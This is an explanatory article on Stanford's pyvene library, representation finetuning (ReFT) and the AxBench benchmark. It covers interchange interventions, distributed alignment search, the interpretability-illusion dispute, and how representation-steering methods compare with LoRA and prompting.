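# pyvene, ReFT and AxBench: Stanford's work on steering language models through their internal representations

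## Editing a model's internal states, and the pyvene library (2021 to March 2024)

pyvene, ReFT and AxBench are three works on controlling language models by changing the numbers that the models compute internally. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora, Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, published them between March 2024 and January 2025. pyvene is a software library for making such changes while a model runs. ReFT (representation finetuning) adapts a model to a task by training the changes and leaving the model's weights alone. AxBench compares methods of this kind with prompting and ordinary finetuning, and prompting beat all the methods that edit a model's internals. "pyvene is where we started", the group writes in Stanford NLP's *Who are we?* The question that joins the three is whether knowledge of a model's internals gives better control of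 it.

### Representations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's representation at that layer. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that many experiments in this field use, the vector has 768 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running representation of the token, the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input.

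A single neuron (one entry in a representation) rarely stands for one thing. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts lie along directions, or more generally in linear subspaces, that combine many neurons. This is a working assumption, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies with strong evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly.

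If a concept has a direction, adding that direction to the representations should push the output towards the concept. A vector used this way is called a steering vector, and the number that scales it is the steering factor. In the library's tutorial, *Introduction to pyvene*, Wu (2024) takes the vector for the word "happy" in a small story-writing model, multiplies it by 0.3 and adds it at every layer as the model writes. The resulting story still has a mean man who makes a girl cry over a balloon, but she gets the balloon and is "so happy" by the end.

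Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find many directions at once. An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each representation as a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has a direction in representation space and usually a description that another language model wrote.

### Swapping representations between inputs

A representation can correlate with a concept that the model never uses. To test for use, researchers change the representation and watch the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, illustrate this with two prompts. The base input is "The capital of Spain is" and the source input is "The capital of Italy is". One runs the model on the source, saves some of the values it computes at the word "Italy", and writes them over the values at "Spain" in the base run. The later layers then compute as usual. If the model now answers "Rome", the swapped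 values carried the country. This is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. (The library's first demonstration swaps just three of the 768 numbers that the first layer's MLP outputs, so it teaches the syntax and little about capitals.)

Researchers use the theory of causal abstraction to interpret such swaps. They write down a simple algorithm for the task and match each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part. Geiger and co-authors developed this test for neural networks in 2021. Because a perfect match is rare, they report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

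The parts can also be directions that span several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a two-neuron network that computes "p and q". Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a blend of p and q, and the network answers "true" when the neurons sum to more than 1.8. With (false, true) as the base input and (true, true) as the source, swapping in the source's p should give "true". But swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network answers "false". Undoing the rotation before the swap and restoring it afterwards gives a sum of 1.88, and the network answers "true".

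Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of the same paper, learns the rotation. Let h_b and h_s be the representations in the base and source runs, and let R be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace. The edited representation is

h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

Multiplying by R gives each representation's coordinates inside the subspace, and Rᵀ turns the difference between the source and base coordinates back into a full-length vector. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. In a one-dimensional example with R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h_b = (1, 2, 3) and h_s = (4, 0, 5), we get R h_b = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and R h_s = 2.4. The difference is 0.2, Rᵀ turns it into (0.12, 0.16, 0), and the edited representation is (1.12, 2.16, 3). The third entry stays at 3, although the source has 5 there, because R's third entry is 0.

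To find R, DAS freezes the network and uses the algorithm to compute the answer each swap should produce. It then adjusts R by gradient descent so that the network, after the swap, puts more probability on that answer. The experimenter still has to pick the layer, the token and the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions as well.

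DAS worked well on the tasks that Geiger and colleagues chose. In one, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike in being equal or unequal. DAS reached 100% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best match with whole neurons. The researchers also tried DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It failed in small ones, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this to mean that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". A more worrying interpretation is that, given enough dimensions to search, DAS finds something to manipulate even when training has not created a mechanism.

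### How pyvene works

Researchers had mostly written their own code for each project of this kind. In pyvene, an intervention is a configuration, a short list of settings that specifies the layer, the component (such as the MLP output), the unit to act on (usually a token position) and the type of intervention: replace, add, collect, or swap within a learned subspace. The user supplies the inputs and the exact position when running the model. Because the configuration is data rather than code, users can save it and share the edited model through a public hub such as Hugging Face. The library also accepts any Python function as an intervention, but Wu promises saving and loading only for the built-in types.

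pyvene works by attaching hooks, which are small functions that run whenever a given component of the model runs. Getter hooks save the representation from the source run, and setter hooks write it into the base run. Recurrent networks call the same component at every time step, so a plain hook would act at all of them. pyvene's hooks track the time step and act only at the one the user chose.

Interventions can run in parallel or in series, and Wu and colleagues show both using the capitals example. In the parallel version, they copy the layer-3 representations of "language" from "The language of Spain is" and of "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is" into "The capital of Spain is". The model's top five next words then include "Italian". In the serial version, they first copy the representation of "language" into the Italy prompt at layer 3, continue that run to layer 10, and then copy its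 representation of the last word into the Spain prompt. "Italian" is again in the top five.

Interventions can also act at chosen steps while a model generates text, and they can contain trainable parameters. DAS is one of the built-in types, and the paper's example trains a single direction at layer 8 so that the Spain prompt yields "Rome". As a test of convenience, the paper uses about 20 lines of code to reproduce a well-known experiment that traces where GPT2-XL stores facts.

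They concede that support for complex schemes "comes at the cost of computational efficiency", and they left scaling across many GPUs to future work. According to PyPI's *recent updates for pyvene* (2025), version 0.1.8 came out on 26 May 2025. It was still the current version in November 2026, although PyPI's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions* describes the library as "under active development". The *pyvene* page on the package tracker DepScope counts about 1,000 downloads a week, which suggests a modest research tool that people still use.

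### Information that a model holds but may not use

In the paper's second case study, Wu and colleagues looked for representations of gender in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The prompts followed the pattern "Sarah walked because", with 47 typically male and 10 typically female names, and the model always continued with the expected "he" or "she". At every layer and token position, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the pronoun from the representation. They also trained a one-dimensional DAS intervention at each location, which swaps the values along a learned direction between a male and a female name to test whether the pronoun flips.

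The probe reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere, but the interventions flipped the pronoun at far fewer places. So gender was readable from many representations that the model did not rely on, at least not along a single direction, when it chose the pronoun. The study used one sentence pattern and ten female names, and DAS could have missed a site where gender takes up two dimensions. Still, the gap is large, and it matters for control because intervening on a direction that detects a concept perfectly may not change the model's output.

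### The interpretability-illusion dispute

The opposite error is also possible, because a learned direction may change the output without being part of how the model normally computes it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen when the direction lies halfway between two others. One varies with the input but has no effect on anything downstream ("disconnected"). The other would affect the output but stays constant on normal inputs ("dormant"). Editing the model's state along the combined direction uses the variation in the disconnected direction to change the dormant one, which then changes the output.

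For example, their toy network turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. In normal use the second value is always zero, and the output depends only on the third. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third value unchanged and moves the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the patch succeeds completely by changing a value that normally has no effect on the output.

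They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct completion is "Mary". They trained DAS directions for the order of the names at layer 8, in the MLP and in the residual stream. They measured how much a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model usually prefers the wrong name.

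| What Makelov and colleagues patched | Cut in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had an effect that patching the whole state did not, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. They considered this an illusion. The residual-stream direction passed the same test, and they accepted it as faithful to the model's computation. They recommended patching the residual stream, since everything the model writes at a token has to pass through it.

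The Stanford group answered within two months. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that inputs naturally make representations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will have a disconnected part. They applied the test to the toy network's third value, which carries the input to the output. With the disconnected part removed, the patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

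That calculation has a flaw, but correcting it does not make the test work. The calculation leaves the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching along unit vectors. At unit length, the output is 5 and the third value passes the test. The "illusory" direction also passes, because its remaining part points the same way. With or without the correction, the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede something similar in a footnote, where they note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction play the faithful role. Their argument relies on real transformers, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

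Wu and colleagues reproduced the GPT-2 results, in which editing the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers and editing the MLP flipped 4%. They interpreted the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also distrusted the preference measure because it would count a shift from 50.5% to 50.25% as a cut of about 50%. That objection holds for near-ties, but GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1 here, so halving its log odds is a real change. Their objection to a further experiment, on factual recall, seems stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, and a direction trained on one example may learn only to return that example's answer.

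Later work partly supports both sides. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on the Mary-and-John task with randomly initialised models, so much of what a DAS result shows depends on the restriction to linear subspaces. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that DAS on Pythia 1B failed to generalise to sentences unlike its training data, while plain activation patching gave consistent scores.

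*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) gives the most direct answer. It compares each learned direction with a swap of the whole representation at the same place, which involves no training. Across six small models, DAS moved the output significantly further than the whole swap at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Their formula for the largest effect of a single direction is ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), where Δ is the difference between the two representations and w is the output's sensitivity to each entry. In the toy network, the whole swap moves the output by 4, and the best single direction moves it by 8.3.

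DAS tends to find such directions because its usual loss keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, to target the effect of the whole swap, most of the excess disappeared. The case that both sides had accepted is also open to question again, because the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than its whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether the excess is an illusion or, in the Stanford group's phrase, "evidence of latent causal structure". They measured swaps between inputs, and warn that the numbers do not apply to steering.

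The excess is a problem when explaining a model, but a dormant pathway that works may be as good as the one the model normally uses when the goal is to change its behaviour. ReFT trains interventions built on DAS for that purpose.

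## ReFT: training edits to representations instead of weights (April to December 2024)

Finetuning adapts a trained model to a task by training it further on examples. Full finetuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a full-size copy of the model for each task. Parameter-efficient finetuning methods freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. The most popular is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix M, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer computes Mx + BAx, with the second term scaled by a constant. If M is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 in total. Adding the scaled BA to M after training lets the finetuned model run as fast as the original.

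Wu, Arora and colleagues kept the model's weights frozen in *ReFT* (2024). DAS had found subspaces where an edit changes a model's answer, so they trained the same kind of edit to produce the answers a task requires.

### From DAS to LoReFT

DAS takes the new value for its subspace from a second input. Someone who wants a model to do a task better has no second input to copy from. LoReFT, the main form of ReFT, therefore computes the new value from the representation itself, as Wh + b:

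h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

As in DAS, R holds r perpendicular unit vectors. W is a second matrix of the same shape, and b is a list of r numbers. In the earlier example, R = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (1, 2, 3), so Rh = 2.2. With W = (1, 0, 0) and b = 0.5, the new value is Wh + b = 1.5. The difference is 1.5 − 2.2 = −0.7. Multiplying it by Rᵀ gives (−0.42, −0.56, 0), and adding that to h gives the edited representation (0.58, 1.44, 3), with the third entry again unchanged.

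Training is simpler than in DAS. Given a prompt x and a desired output y, gradient descent adjusts R, W and b to minimise

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the edited model gives to each token of the output. (For classification tasks, they also train a small classifier on the last layer.) Unlike DAS, LoReFT needs no hypothesis about what its subspace carries. It needs only examples, and the subspace is whatever lowers the loss.

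A cheaper variant, DiReFT, drops the perpendicular vectors and the subtraction:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

With W₁ = (1, 0, 0), W₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the same b, DiReFT gives (1.9, 3.2, 3). It adds 1.5 along the direction W₂, whereas LoReFT sets the component along that direction to 1.5. DiReFT is close to LoRA applied directly to the residual stream.

### Where the edits go

In the ReFT framework, an intervention consists of a function, the token positions it acts on, and a layer. A ReFT method is a set of interventions that do not overlap. This definition also covers older methods such as steering vectors, which apply the function h + c·a at every position in one layer, where h is the hidden representation, a is the vector and c is the steering factor.

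LoReFT edits only the first few and last few tokens of the prompt, and none of the tokens that the model generates, so the extra computation doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that editing a single token always did worse than editing several, while editing too many slowed training. The edits still affect the whole output, because the model attends to its stored computations on the prompt each time it generates a token. The group had not expected this to work so well. On the project page, Stanford NLP suggests that one may only need "to put a few first tokens into the right states". Unlike a LoRA update, the edits cannot be merged into the weights, so they add some time to generation. Editing the last prompt token in 10 layers added about 0.05 seconds when generating 256 tokens.

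R and W each have r × d entries, where d is the width of the representations, and b has r entries, so a layer needs 2rd + r parameters if all edited positions share them. At rank 8 and width 4,096, that is 65,544 parameters per layer. Editing all 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, takes about 2.1 million parameters, or 0.031% of the model, compared with 0.826% for the LoRA baseline.

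The group released the method as pyreft, a library that runs on pyvene. The user adds a rank to a pyvene configuration and trains the edits with standard Hugging Face tools. The edits for an instruction-following model take up less than a megabyte.

### The 2024 results

Wu and colleagues tested ReFT on four kinds of task. The commonsense benchmark combines eight multiple-choice datasets, which the model answers without writing out any reasoning. The arithmetic benchmark consists of four sets of word problems, and the model reasons step by step before it answers. For instruction-following, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the model won. The researchers also tested RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. DoRA, in the table below, is a refinement of LoRA.

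| Benchmark and model | LoReFT | LoRA | DoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | 78.1 | – |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | – |
| Commonsense, Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | 85.2 | – |
| Instruction-following, Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | – | 80.9 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | – | – |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | – | – |
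| GLUE, RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | – | 85.6 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | – | 88.6 |

LoReFT did best on commonsense and instruction-following, did worse than other methods on arithmetic, and was about level on GLUE. Perhaps most strikingly, it scored 81.9 on instruction-following after training on only 1,000 examples for 18 minutes on one GPU, slightly above LoRA trained on 64 times as much data. On commonsense, about half of its lead over DoRA on LLaMA-7B comes from one dataset, HellaSwag, where LoReFT scored 93.1 and DoRA 84.8.

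Wu and colleagues said the arithmetic results came out as they did because the task is harder and because an edit to the prompt must lose influence as the output gets longer. The second explanation fits poorly with their instruction-following scores, which also came from long outputs.

### How fair was the comparison?

The group ran LoReFT and DiReFT themselves but copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers. This favoured the baselines in one respect, because Wu and colleagues chose their settings on 300 held-out maths problems, while they report that much of the earlier work tuned directly on the test sets.

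LoReFT had the advantage of longer training, with 6 passes over the commonsense data and 12 over the arithmetic data, while LoRA and DoRA had 3 over each. In the appendix, Wu and colleagues repeated the LoReFT runs with 3 passes and a matching number of updates. Its commonsense averages hardly changed (79.5 on LLaMA-7B and 83.1 on LLaMA-13B), so longer training does not explain its lead there. On arithmetic, its 7B score fell to 39.3, and its deficit against LoRA grew from 4.3 points to 7.6. They did not try the longer schedule on LoRA.

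The headline claim that LoReFT is 15 to 65 times more parameter-efficient than LoRA depends heavily on the size of the LoRA baseline, which can be much smaller. In *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using the chat version of Llama-2 7B. LoRA scored 38.5 with 0.826% of the model's parameters and only slightly lower, 36.7, with an eighth as many (0.103%). ReFT scored 29.0 with 0.031%.

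### Is ReFT more interpretable?

Wu and colleagues conclude that ReFT is "more interpretable than any existing PEFTs" (parameter-efficient finetuning methods), but the evidence is thin. In one experiment, they split a rank-8 LoReFT in two and trained one half to complete English text in German and the other to follow instructions in English. With both halves switched on, LLaMA-7B answered English questions with lists of advice in German. This demonstrates that separately trained subspaces can combine, but the experiment has only two sample questions and no scores.

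They also tested how much a single edit can store by training one direction and one number, 4,097 parameters in all, to make LLaMA-7B recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The edit changed only the representation of the last token in a short prompt. At most layers, the model reproduced the first 2,048 tokens without error. It had probably seen the book in training, and it could reproduce only 128 random tokens. That is still a lot for one direction, and it seems to make trained directions harder to interpret. If training can store 128 arbitrary tokens in a direction, we can infer little about what the direction normally means from its effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that DAS directions can have larger effects than the whole representation raises a similar doubt.

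Another appendix helps to show which parts of LoReFT do the work. The group removed pieces of the formula and reran the arithmetic benchmark, three runs for each variant:

| Edit | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector: h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Set the subspace to fixed values: h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| LoReFT without the subtraction | 42.9 | 49.3 |
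| LoReFT without perpendicular vectors | 42.4 | 49.0 |

The subtraction and the perpendicular vectors, which LoReFT inherits from DAS, make no clear difference once the edit depends on the input. W matters because it lets the edit vary with the representation. The fixed vector, in effect a trained steering vector in every layer, did much worse. So interpretability research led the group to a useful place to train, but the theory behind DAS does little to explain the scores. Wu and colleagues write that how ReFT works "deserve[s] deeper exploration", and suggest that it may create new causal pathways as well as strengthen existing ones.

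### Later tests on long reasoning

In 2025, Huang and colleagues independently confirmed ReFT's weakness on maths and blamed its fixed token positions. Their method uses attention scores, alone or combined with gradients, to pick positions that carry or pass on a lot of information, and trains LoReFT-style edits there. The best variants reached 32.8 on GSM8K, against ReFT's 29.0, with about half the parameters, but still trailed the small LoRA. Eleven runs with randomly chosen positions averaged about 26.8, so ReFT's first and last tokens were only slightly better than a random choice.

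In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested LoReFT and LoRA on five newer Llama and Qwen models, using an easier and a harder group of maths benchmarks for each. LoReFT's average score was below LoRA's in all ten cases and below the untuned model's in nine. With Llama-3.1 8B, for instance, the untuned model averaged 84.8 on the easier benchmarks, compared with 85.2 for LoRA and 76.7 for LoReFT. These models had already been trained extensively on such problems, and LoRA also failed to improve on the untuned model in five of the ten cases. The tests therefore mainly show that LoReFT damages existing skills more than LoRA does, which is a serious fault in a method for adapting finished models.

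Liang and colleagues looked for the cause in a related method, RED, which scales and shifts the representation of every token. They had a RED-tuned model begin solutions and the untuned model finish them. Accuracy fell as the RED-tuned opening got longer. They also found that many of RED's edits moved representations along the direction that encodes the size of numbers, by more than was needed to start causing mistakes in addition. They linked only 21 errors, 18% of the total, to confused or forgotten numbers.

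Their fix, BREP, trains only on the beginnings of solutions, edits only the first generated tokens, and keeps the added vector close to a target length. On the easier benchmarks for Llama-3.1 8B, it scored 87.2. It beat LoRA's average in all ten cases, often by less than a point. BREP shows that editing representations need not harm mathematical reasoning, although it fixes RED-style edits and doesn't change LoReFT.

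The most useful test of the fading explanation came from the ReFT group's *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which compared versions of LoRA and DiReFT that act on every token with versions that act only on the prompt. The group trained Llama-3.1 8B on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On all tokens, a rank-8 DiReFT scored 66.9 and a rank-1 LoRA, with roughly as many parameters, scored 67.0. The scores fell to 60.1 and 58.8 when the methods acted only on the prompt. This suggests that much of ReFT's trouble with arithmetic came from editing only the prompt, and that LoRA has the same trouble when restricted in this way. The results are noisy, though. A rank-8 LoRA scored higher on the prompt alone (62.2) than on all tokens (53.5), and Lanpouthakoun and colleagues have no clear explanation for the GSM8K gap.

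The influence of a prompt-only edit also doesn't simply fade with distance. They trained models to write texts of a requested length, up to 20,000 tokens, and expected the effect to weaken as the text went on. LoRA on the prompt alone followed the requested lengths as well as ordinary LoRA did. With prompt-only DiReFT, the model instead learned to write at length without stopping at the requested length, and on most requests for 2,000 tokens or more it kept writing until it hit the limit of 32,000.

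### Where the method stands

On general instruction data, DiReFT now looks competitive with LoRA at similar sizes. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues finetuned the base version of Llama-3.1 8B and averaged its scores on three benchmarks. With edits on all tokens, a rank-16 DiReFT scored 52.7, compared with 49.6 for a rank-1 LoRA and 51.3 for the best LoRA of any rank they tried. On a 1B model, the best LoRA scored higher than the best DiReFT. They prefer DiReFT to LoReFT because they found it the most effective form of ReFT, so the group has dropped the parts taken from DAS.

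The group has also changed its argument for efficiency, which in 2024 was based on the number of trained parameters. By 2026 it was arguing that speed matters more to a company that serves each user a separately finetuned model. Generating text for many users at once is slow if each needs a different add-on at every token. A prompt-only method avoids this because it can discard the add-on after processing the prompt. With 512 add-ons on Llama-3.1 70B, prompt-only DiReFT generated text 1.9 times as fast as ordinary LoRA. Prompt-only LoRA was 1.87 times as fast, so nearly all of the gain comes from restricting the edits to the prompt rather than from editing representations instead of weights.

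LoRA remains the standard choice for finetuning, while ReFT has become a family of research methods. *HEFT* (2025) mentions versions for training across separate data holders and for combining several skills. Researchers also use ReFT to steer models towards one chosen concept or behaviour, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats a rank-4 LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench.

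## AxBench: steering methods against prompting and finetuning (January 2025)

By the end of 2024, researchers had proposed many ways to steer a model through its representations, but they had mostly tested them on a few narrow tasks and rarely compared them with prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a common test with two tasks. In concept detection, a method must tell from the model's representations whether a text contains a concept. In steering, it must make the model's output show the concept. They ran both tasks on the instruction-tuned 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

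Expectations were highest for SAEs. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer. The AxBench paper uses the same bridge to illustrate how its test works.

### From a feature label to a score

AxBench takes its concepts from the feature labels of GemmaScope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2. The labels are machine-written and listed on a public website, Neuronpedia. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Every concept therefore has an SAE feature that supposedly stands for it, which should favour the SAEs if the labels are right.

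GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first classifies the genre of a concept, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", as ordinary text, code or maths. It then creates the positive training examples by answering 72 instructions of that genre and mentioning the bridge in each answer. The 72 negative examples are Gemma's answers to other instructions from all three genres, with no concept mentioned in the request. According to Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code repository, the data for one concept cost less than a cent.

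The detection test adds hard negatives. To make them, GPT-4o-mini lists phrases related to the concept, keeps those with several meanings, and writes answers that use an unrelated meaning. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a hard negative might be a text about the card game bridge, so a detector that reacts to the word alone would wrongly flag it. A detector scores every token in a text, and the highest token score becomes the text's score. The group reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

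For steering, the researchers draw ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a standard collection of user requests. The model answers each one at 14 steering factors between 0.2 and 5. GPT-4o-mini then rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: how well it incorporates the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i), and how fluent it is (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

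3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and is 0 if any rating is 0. Suppose the instruction is to explain how to bake bread. A fluent recipe that barely touches on the bridge might get ratings of 2, 2 and 1, which give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A fluent recipe with no bridge in it gets 2, 2 and 0, and so scores 0. Praise for the bridge that ignores the bread also scores 0.

The group picks the factor that scores best on five of the instructions and reports its score on the other five. Choosing among 14 factors with only five answers makes the score for any one concept noisy, but averaging over 500 concepts removes most of the noise.

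The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three ratings are 1, so a method that averages 0.25 must have scored 0 on at least three quarters of its answers.

### How the methods find a direction

Most of the methods produce one vector w per concept and differ in how they find it. They detect the concept by taking the dot product h·w for each token's representation h, and they steer by adding αw to h, where α depends on the steering factor.

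DiffMean (difference in means) needs no training. It averages the representations of all tokens in the positive examples, does the same for the negative examples, and subtracts:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

If the averages were (1, 2, 3) and (1, 0, 3), w would be (0, 2, 0), which the group then scales to length 1. The data may work against this method because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones. The difference between the averages can therefore also include differences between the two models' prose. That would help on most of the detection test, where the ordinary negatives again come from Gemma, but it would not help with steering.

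The linear probe learns w by predicting whether each token comes from a positive or a negative example. For the supervised steering vector, the researchers instead add w to every token's representation and train w to make the positive examples more probable, much as in finetuning.

An SAE already has two directions for each feature. Wu and colleagues detect concepts with the encoder direction, which measures how active the feature is. They steer by adding the decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes when the SAE rebuilds the representation. The plain SAE method uses the feature whose label supplied the concept. Since the other methods learn from labelled examples, the group also tested SAE-A, which ignores the feature labels and picks the feature with the highest AUROC on the training data.

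### ReFT-r1

ReFT-r1, the group's own new method, trains a single vector to do both jobs. For each token it computes a number called a latent,

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. It then finds the k largest latents in the text, takes their average m, and adds the same vector to every token:

hᵢ + m·w

For example, if k is 2 and the latents of a five-token text are 0, 4, 1, 6 and 0, then m = (4 + 6)/2 = 5, and every token gets 5w. Training adjusts w to minimise

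−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + λ Σ aᵢ

The first sum is LoReFT's training loss for a response y to an instruction x. The second sum includes only tokens outside the top k, so it adds λ × 1 in the example. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) re-ran ReFT-r1 in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* with k = 8 and λ = 0.005, and trained it on both positive and negative examples.

The loss encourages detection even though it has no explicit classification term. On a text about the bridge, adding w should make the words about the bridge more probable, so w has to work as a steering vector. The edit is only large if some latents are large, so w also has to match the representations of tokens that carry the concept. On an ordinary text, the same edit would make the right words less probable, which favours small latents there. The penalty keeps the latents of the remaining tokens small.

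The top-k step is used only during training. Afterwards, detection uses the latents, and steering adds αw as in DiffMean. The steering factor, rather than the text, then determines the strength.

### The prompts and the finetuning baselines

For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a steering prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it in front of the instruction. In a short request, they ask for a prompt that makes the steered model include the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context", and they allow examples. The result is a decent automatic prompt, with no search for better wording and no steering factor to tune.

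The wording of the prompt matters. Yang and colleagues compared such prompts with a fixed template that tells the model to answer with content related to the concept. On the 2B model, the written prompts raised the concept rating by 0.96 points, compared with 0.77 for the template, and lowered the instruction rating by 0.11, compared with 0.30.

In the detection test, "prompting" instead means asking GPT-4o-mini to rate how strongly a concept is present in the text. This measures GPT-4o-mini's ability to recognize the concept and doesn't use Gemma's representations. Another baseline, bag of words, uses only the text's word counts.

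The finetuning baselines are full finetuning, LoRA and LoReFT. Because of its cost, full finetuning covers only 20 concepts on the 2B model.

### The results

The table gives averages over the sites. The two right-hand columns split the steering score by model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
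| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full finetuning | – | 0.676 | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – | – | – |

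Detection was fairly easy. DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 score almost the same, and counting words comes within 0.03 of them, despite the hard negatives. The plain SAE is the exception, at 0.695. Its score rises to 0.917 when the feature is chosen using labelled data, so the SAEs did contain features that respond to most of the concepts, but relying on the feature labels often led to the wrong ones being chosen.

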